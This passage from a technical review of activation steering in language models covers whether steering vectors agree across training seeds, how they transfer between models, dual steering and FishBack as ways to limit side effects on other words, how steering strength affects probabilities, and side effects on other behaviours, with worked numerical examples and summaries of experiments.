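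A vector can also be computed without training, by subtracting the average activation on the made-up name from the average activation on the real one, such as "London". These vectors also worked well in early layers. But the trained vectors for functions had very low cosine similarity with these differences, no higher for the matching function than for the others. When Wang, Engels and colleagues trained the vector for one function five times with different random seeds, the five vectors also had low similarity with one another.

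Null-space components may explain why different seeds produce different vectors. If each seed starts training from a different random vector, any part of that vector that doesn't affect the loss receives no gradient and stays in the final vector, unless a penalty shrinks it. The vectors could also be different solutions that work through different parts of the later layers.

Averaging the vectors would help distinguish these explanations. If each vector is a shared part plus an unrelated remainder, and any two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.2, then a single vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the shared part, and the average of five would have 0.75. If the remainders have no effect, the average should work about as well as the individual vectors at the same strength, but if the vectors are separate solutions, the average might work much worse.

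Only methods with randomness in training, such as preference optimisation, vary in this way. The mean difference is always the same for a given model and dataset, as is Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W for a given model and word list. A logistic or least-squares probe with a ridge penalty also has a single best solution.

### Copying a vector to a related model

Researchers can transfer steering to another model by copying the vector's numbers, translating the vector with a map fitted between the two models, or applying the method that produced the vector to the new model.

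Copying a direction from one model to another requires both to have activations of the same length and to use roughly the same coordinates. Models fine-tuned from the same base model usually meet the first condition and may meet the second. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested this on the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo-3-7B, using directions for ten traits. Each version wrote text under the influence of a trait, and directions from either version reduced the loss on both versions' text. For ordinary text, the Instruct direction cut the loss by 61.3% on the Instruct version's text and by 57.3% on the Think version's. The reduction across versions was smaller for text containing only numbers, and the paper reports that the result did not hold between model families.

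These figures measure the likelihood of existing text, which is easier to change than what a model writes. Ward and colleagues did change what a model writes, using a backtracking vector derived from a base model. The vector caused backtracking in the reasoning model built from that base model, but not in the base model itself. The direction carried over, but it has this effect only in a model whose later layers respond to it.

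### Fitting a map between models

When two models differ in size, researchers can run both on the same text and fit an affine map h_T ≈ Bh_S + b from the source model's activations to the target's. A steering vector v is a difference between activations, so the constant b cancels and the vector becomes Bv. Transferring a probe with weights w requires a map from target to source, h_S ≈ Ch_T + c. Then w·h_S ≈ (Cᵀw)·h_T + w·c, so the new weights are Cᵀw. When B is invertible and C is its inverse, these are the two rules from the start of this section.

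Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, followed both rules. They fitted maps between Gemma-2 2B and 9B and used them to transfer mean differences that made the model answer in another European language. Averaged over languages, the transferred vectors worked without any request for that language in the prompt. For some languages, however, the transferred vector hardly worked at all, while for others it worked about as well as one computed in the target model. Transfer tended to be better for more common languages. Vectors for general formatting instructions transferred less well.

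The map loses information. When Chen and colleagues replaced the 9B model's activations with ones mapped from the 2B model, the 9B model's loss on ordinary text rose from 2.36 to 3.28. The map can't supply features that only the larger model represents.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used the same two sizes of Gemma-2 but transferred a vector v as Bv + b. The b is the same for every behavior and doesn't change sign when v does, so the transferred vectors for steering towards a behavior and away from it would no longer be opposites. Bello and colleagues compared the 9B model's log-odds when steered with transferred vectors and when steered with its own, on the multiple-choice datasets that Tan and colleagues had used. For most datasets, the two sets of log-odds were highly correlated across questions.

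This is weaker evidence than it appears, because with no steering at all the two sets would be identical and the correlation would be 1. At small steering strengths, the large differences between questions that existed before steering could keep the correlation high even if the transferred vector had no effect. Correlating the *changes* in log-odds would avoid this problem. Bello and colleagues also mention another 2025 study that got mixed or negative results with affine maps.

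Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map A between the unembedding vectors of two models that share a tokenizer, then applied A to steering vectors. By the coordinate rules, this is the wrong map, because activations change by A⁻ᵀ. Multiplying by A is correct only if A preserves angles, in which case A and A⁻ᵀ differ by at most a scale factor. (When the target has more dimensions, A(AᵀA)⁻¹ takes the place of A⁻ᵀ.)

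Yet vectors transferred this way from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter model mostly had effects similar to those of its own vectors, for behaviors including corrigibility and sycophancy. In the same study, the cosine similarities between tokens were much the same across models within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, so the fitted maps probably came close to preserving angles, which may explain the result. The similarities agreed less well within Gemma 2. The steering experiments did not test the method on that family, which would be a good place to compare A with the corrected map.

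### Transfer between model families

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, run every model on the same 300 prompts, called anchors. They describe a direction by its cosine similarity with each anchor's activation, after subtracting the average activation, which gives 300 numbers whatever the model's size. They average these numbers over several source models, then build a vector for a new model by summing its anchor activations, weighted by these averages. The method needs no shared tokenizer, no fitted map and no labelled examples of the concept for the new model.

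For ten concepts, mean differences from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with one another in anchor coordinates, but only 0.19 with those from Gemma. Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise this agreement, which will have raised the numbers somewhat. Directions learned on other families also distinguished positive from negative sentiment better in the first four models than in Gemma, with average scores of 0.88 and 0.61 on a test where guessing scores 0.5.

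Agreement between models also doesn't show that the direction represents the intended concept. For toxicity, the positive prompts were toxic comments and the negative prompts were news articles, so the mean difference could include everything that distinguishes comments from news. Other models would represent that difference too, so the confound would transfer along with the concept.

The reconstruction also changes the vector. If Â is the matrix of normalised anchor activations, describing v and rebuilding it gives ÂᵀÂv instead of v, even within the same model. This exaggerates the directions in which the anchors vary most.

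### Repeating the recipe

Recomputing a direction from the new model with the same method avoids having to match coordinates between the two models. For a mean difference, this requires running the prompts again. A ratio-defined direction needs only the word list and the new unembedding matrix, so there is little reason to translate one with a fitted map. The word list may need changes, because the new tokenizer can split words that were single tokens before.

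The same method can produce different results in different models. In the NormBank audit, for example, Qwen's vectors behaved differently from those of the other three models. A researcher who applies a method to a new model therefore has to repeat the tests on that model.

Recipes that don't depend on coordinates have an advantage here. The causal inner product between two word-pair differences, γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z, stays the same when the coordinates change, unlike the ordinary dot product. This may help explain why only the causal inner product separated the concepts in Gemma-2B.

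## Side effects on other words' probabilities

A steering vector can change the odds between two words as intended but also raise the probability of a third. Suppose a model completes "He is my" with "father", "mother" or "friend", whose logits are 2, 0 and 0. A steering vector that adds −1, +1 and +1.5 to these logits makes "mother" as likely as "father", but it also raises the probability of "friend" from 0.11 to 0.45. Changing the logit of "friend" by about −0.43 instead would have kept its probability at 0.11.

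The ratio definition allows this because "friend" belongs to no matched pair. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues criticize earlier work on logit differences, including their own papers on the causal inner product, for allowing this.

No fixed vector can avoid the problem after every prompt. If "father" and "mother" had started equally likely, the same changes of −1 and +1 would have required a shift of +0.43 for "friend" instead of −0.43. Park and colleagues therefore propose dual steering, which adapts the change in the activation to the model's current predictions.

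### Steering the expected word vector

Dual steering uses the expected unembedding vector, an average of all the word vectors weighted by the model's probabilities:

φ(λ) = E[γ | λ] = Σ P(y | λ)γ(y).

If a model gives "king" a probability of 0.7 and "queen" 0.3, then φ is 0.7γ("king") + 0.3γ("queen"). Let β be the weights of a probe for the concept. Plain steering adds them to the activation, giving λ + tβ. Dual steering instead looks for an activation λ_t whose expected word vector has moved by that amount:

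φ(λ_t) = φ(λ) + tβ.

This also resolves the mismatch that Yao and colleagues described, because probe weights change with the coordinates as unembedding vectors do.

To reproduce the opening example, let γ("father") = (−1, 0), γ("mother") = (1, 0) and γ("friend") = (1.5, 1), and let the activation be (−1, 0.5). The logits are 1, −1 and −1, which give the same probabilities as 2, 0 and 0. The reading direction is γ("mother") − γ("father") = (2, 0), and adding half of it to the activation causes the leak to "friend". Only "friend" has a nonzero second entry, so the second entry of φ is the probability of "friend", and adding a multiple of (2, 0) to φ does not change that probability. The table compares three ways of making "father" and "mother" equally likely, including the formula Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W for ratio-defined directions.

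| Method | Change in activation | P("father") and P("mother") | P("friend") | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition of the reading direction | (1, 0) | 0.274 each | 0.452 | 0.576 |
| Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W | (1, −1.5) | 0.422 each | 0.155 | 0.303 |
| Dual steering | (1, −1.93) | 0.447 each | 0.107 | 0.293 |

All three meet the ratio definition because there is no off-target pair to disturb. The formula is close to dual steering here, but it weights every vocabulary entry equally. This matters much more when the vocabulary contains thousands of words irrelevant to the prompt.

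Dual steering also follows a curve. A first change of (1, −1.93) raises the log-odds of "mother" by 2, but raising them by another 2 requires a further change of (1, −1.07).

### Why dual steering changes the least

Park and colleagues call a distribution concept-factorisable if each paired word's probability is a product of two parts. For gender, P("mother") would be P(female) × P(parent) and P("father") would be P(male) × P(parent), while the unpaired word "friend" would have a single probability. Ideal steering changes P(female) and P(male) but leaves the off-target distribution, made up of P(parent) and P("friend"), unchanged.

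The condition is strict, because every pair must have the same odds in a given context.

The minimal-change theorem describes the activation λ′ whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the original predictions, among all activations for which the probe gives the same target value, β·λ′ = c. This divergence is A(λ′) − φ(λ)·λ′ plus a constant, where A is the logarithm of the normaliser. The gradient of A is φ, so the gradient of the divergence is φ(λ′) − φ(λ). At the minimum, this gradient must be at right angles to every direction that leaves β·λ′ unchanged, so it must be a multiple of β. Therefore φ(λ′) = φ(λ) + tβ for some number t, which is dual steering.

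This part of the proof doesn't need the distribution to factorise. If it does factorise, the divergence splits into

(original probability of all paired words) × (divergence in the concept) + (divergence in the off-target distribution).

If the probe is right, all the candidate activations have the same concept probability and therefore the same first term, so minimising the total divergence minimises the off-target term. In the example, the divergence is 0.293 + 0.283 for plain addition and 0.293 + 0 for dual steering.

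Park and colleagues also explain why plain addition tends to leak probability to other words. Under matching assumptions, adding an activation difference minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the new predictions to the old ones. The concept term is then weighted by the probability of the paired words *after* steering. Moving probability from "father" and "mother" to "friend" reduces that weight, so minimizing this divergence favors the leak.

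### Computing the path

The equation φ(λ_t) = φ(λ) + tβ may have no solution. An average of word vectors can't lie outside the region that the word vectors enclose, and adding tβ can take it outside. Park and colleagues therefore take small steps Δλ that satisfy

Cov[γ | λ]Δλ = εβ,

where Cov[γ | λ] is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities. This closely resembles the formula for ratio-defined directions. If every vocabulary entry were equally likely and β were γ_W, the first step would point along Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W.

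The equation also has no solution when the model is so confident that "father" and "uncle" hold all the probability, because the weighted covariance then contains no variation between male and female words. The algorithm adds 0.005 times the identity matrix to the covariance, solves for the direction, takes a step of fixed length, and recomputes the covariance at the new activation. When the original equation has no solution, the first steps spread probability over more words until the concept varies enough to steer.

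The language model they tested has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so they computed the covariance from the 20,000 most likely ones and solved each step approximately with 20 iterations of a standard method. This still takes far more computation than adding a fixed vector.

### Averaging activations or expected word vectors

Park and colleagues tested two directions, each computed from two groups of contexts, one with the base value of a concept and one with the target value. The first is the usual difference between the groups' mean final activations. The second is the difference between their mean expected word vectors, φ(λ). When a model is almost certain of the next word, φ(λ) is close to that word's unembedding vector, so the second direction is roughly the average difference between the vectors of the words predicted in the two groups. Unlike a direction computed from matched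 pairs, it can pick up an unrelated difference if the groups predict different verbs.

The experiments on Gemma-3-4B used more than 300 word pairs covering three changes of verb form and the change from English to French. The contexts came from ordinary web text, and the experiments included only those in which the three most likely tokens were all on the same side of the word pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7.

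They also tested MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images. The activation comes from the caption, and the softmax is over images instead of words. A picture of a cat with a bicycle is paired with a picture of a dog with a bicycle. A picture containing both animals has no partner, so steering from cat to dog should not change its probability.

They measured off-target effects in three ways at the same target concept probability:

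- the total probability of the paired words or images, which should stay constant;
- the KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering;
- the change in the ranking of off-target items, with more weight on items that were likely to begin with.

Dual steering and plain addition both reached the target concept, but dual steering generally preserved the rest of the distribution better on all three measures, whichever direction it used. After a prompt ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while plain addition gave much of that probability to the word "to" along the way. Steering the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs with plain addition made a picture of a cat and a dog the top result for part of the path.

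However, plain addition often worked well when the steering direction was the mean difference between activations. For several concepts, it kept the total probability of the pairs steady and the KL divergence low, although the rankings could still change. This fits the argument about coordinates, because an activation difference is the right kind of vector to add to an activation. Park and colleagues attribute the result to contexts in which the paired words already have nearly all the probability, provided that the direction favors those words over neutral ones. They selected contexts in a way that made this common, so plain addition might change other words' probabilities more in ordinary text.

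The experiments didn't include Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, the vector from earlier work by the same team. The experiments demonstrate side effects on other words' probabilities for other vectors, while the criticism of logit differences is based on the mathematics.

The theorem also relies on a doubtful assumption about the probe, that all activations with the same probe value have the same concept probability, even far from the training data. Dual steering usually produced a lower concept probability than natural contexts with the same probe value, so a probe can indicate success before the output has changed enough. Park and colleagues still found less off-target change than with plain addition, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this when the assumption fails.

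### Extending the method to middle layers

Dual steering works only at the final layer, but later work in 2026 carries the idea further back. The starting point is an approximation that Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use for vectors added just before the output:

KL divergence ≈ ½ × variance of the logit changes,

where each word counts in proportion to its original probability. Raising every logit equally costs nothing, and changing an unlikely word's logit costs little. For plain addition in the opening example, the formula gives 0.43, compared with a true value of 0.576, so it is already inaccurate at that strength. Entesari and colleagues prove that the gradient of a penalty built from this formula also approximates the gradient for whole responses. The error grows with the square of the steering strength, and the proof doesn't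 cover large interventions.

Adding a vector δ at a middle layer changes the final activation by roughly J(x)δ. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, use this to approximate the KL divergence as ½δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀCov[γ | λ]J. They then look for the δ that minimizes this approximation while producing a chosen change in the probe's output. That δ is proportional to G⁻¹q, where q = Jᵀβ is the gradient of the probe's output, with a small correction because G is nearly singular.

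They tested this on three changes of verb form. For each method, the table gives the median ratio of its off-target KL divergence to FishBack's at the same concept probability. A value above 1 means that FishBack's divergence was typically lower.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Inference-time intervention, which uses probes on attention heads | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
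| The gradient q alone | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

FishBack had lower divergence than the mean difference used in contrastive activation addition in about 70% of comparisons. These comparisons exclude cases in which either method failed to reach the target. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the table covers early and middle layers. FishBack's advantage over the plain gradient was no longer significant about three quarters of the way through those models.

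FishBack computes a new direction for each prompt, so it loses much of the convenience of a steering vector. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tests a reusable version that takes its target from four prompts, averages G over four reference prompts, and adds the same vector to eight new prompts. The average change was in the intended direction in all 24 settings, across four models. KL divergence on continuations of the reference prompts was about 3 to 6 times lower than for a gradient vector computed without G. But G was computed from those same reference prompts, and the comparison did not include a mean-difference vector, which may be harder to beat.

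### How steering strength changes probabilities

Leakage depends on strength as well as direction. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse mean differences in a simplified model that has learned its training probabilities perfectly. For each word z, let M(z) be the average of log P(z | x) over the positive prompts minus its average over the negative ones. Adding the mean difference with strength α changes the probabilities to

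P_α(z | x) ∝ P(z | x) exp(αM(z)).

As α increases, log P_α(z | x) changes at the rate M(z) − M̄, where M̄ is the average of M under the current probabilities. A word therefore gains probability while its M is above M̄ and loses probability once M̄ exceeds its M. Because M̄ always rises with α, each word's probability has a single peak, except that words with the highest M keep gaining probability and those with the lowest M keep losing it.

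In the opening example, the values of M would be −1 for "father", 1 for "mother" and 1.5 for "friend". The log-odds of "mother" against "father" keep rising by 2 per unit of strength, but the probability of "mother" peaks at about 0.29 near strength 1.35 and falls to 0.18 at strength 3, where the probability of "friend" is 0.81.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that every word belongs to one concept and that only words of the target concept become more likely in the positive prompts, which rules out a word like "friend". Under these assumptions, the probabilities of off-target words peak at lower steering strengths than those of target words. This suggests that some intermediate strength will work well, although a confounded dataset could break that pattern.

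Near α = 0, the model's average loss follows the half-variance formula, rising by ½α² times the average variance of M. At large strengths in a real transformer, the final normalisation shrinks the prompt's contribution towards zero, so the model makes the same predictions whatever the prompt. Experiments on eleven language models showed the peaks, the rise in loss near α = 0 and its levelling off at large strengths. The share of responses containing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions where punctuation became the most likely output.

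Taimeskhanov and colleagues note a slight disagreement with the 2023 theorem of Park, Choe and Veitch, under which steering leaves off-target concepts unchanged. But the theorem is about the odds between the words in a pair, whereas they average the probabilities of all of a concept's words. Those probabilities can fall together without changing the odds within any pair. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also steer with a difference between activation means, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

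### Preference and utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate the intended change from the leak by computing two log-odds. Let P₊ and P₋ be the probabilities of two matched answers, with and without the concept. Then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋), and utility = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)].

With "mother" and "father" as the answers, plain addition raises preference from −2 to 0 but lowers utility from 2.13 to 0.19. Dual steering raises preference by the same amount and leaves utility at 2.13. Utility therefore measures the same quantity as Park and colleagues' total probability of paired words, on a different scale.

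For longer answers, "utility" is too broad a name for what P₊ + P₋ measures. A request for a restaurant review has a great many good answers, and the sum covers only two of them. Steering that moved probability from those two to a better-written review would count as a loss of utility.

On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose almost linearly at small strengths and then levelled off, while utility peaked near zero strength. Xu and colleagues explain this by proposing that activations normally lie near a curved surface, and that later layers process them less reliably as steering pushes them away from it. Their fitted curves had R² above 0.95 in most cases, but the preference curve has nine adjustable parameters, so the close fit is weak evidence that such a surface exists.

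They also introduced SPLIT, a training method that makes both matched answers more likely and adds a penalty when the preference is below a chosen margin. On ten AxBench concepts, its vectors scored 1.648 on Gemma, compared with 1.555 for RePS and 1.055 for the mean difference. On Qwen, they scored 1.650, a negligible gain over RePS at 1.641, while the mean difference scored 0.995.

### Side effects on other behaviors

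Word probabilities may not reveal a change in how a model behaves over a whole response. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) steered three models with mean differences and had another model score the responses on 67 behaviors. Steering had a significant side effect in between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviors tested. A single dimension, running from terse to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance in these effects.

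The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign. No measure of similarity between two vectors can predict this, because it gives the same value in either order. This includes the causal inner product, which correctly implies symmetric effects on word pairs at the final layer, but these vectors were applied at middle layers. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variance.

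In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that some of this unpredictability is unavoidable. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, so if a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of the concepts' directions must overlap. Their hypothesis keeps the idea that concepts are directions but drops the requirement that independent concepts be at right angles.

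For each prompt, the axis of a cylinder is the difference between the activation with the target concept and the activation without it. A steering vector has a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it. Under the hypothesis, the perpendicular part speeds up or delays the concept depending on which sector of the cylinder it points into. The size of the perpendicular part has a predictable effect, but the favorable sector varies from prompt to prompt, and many combinations of overlapping concepts can produce the same axis.

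They tested this with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B chat models. Shrinking the sideways part delayed both the concept's appearance and the point at which the text became incoherent. Prompts with similar axes didn't need similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.034). These results fit the hypothesis, though a noisy estimate of each axis could also produce the near-zero correlation. Their pictures of the cylinder are weaker evidence, because they found its axis by applying PCA to optimised vectors that all started along the activation difference.

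The impossibility result applies only to predictions made from the axis and the steering vector alone, and a researcher with access to the model can use more information. Ong and colleagues used unsteered text to fit a map from the steered layer to a later one, then applied a probe for each behavior. This method correctly predicted the sign of 68 to 78% of the side effects it flagged as large. However, they predicted averages over many prompts, while Gao and colleagues' claim is about individual prompts.
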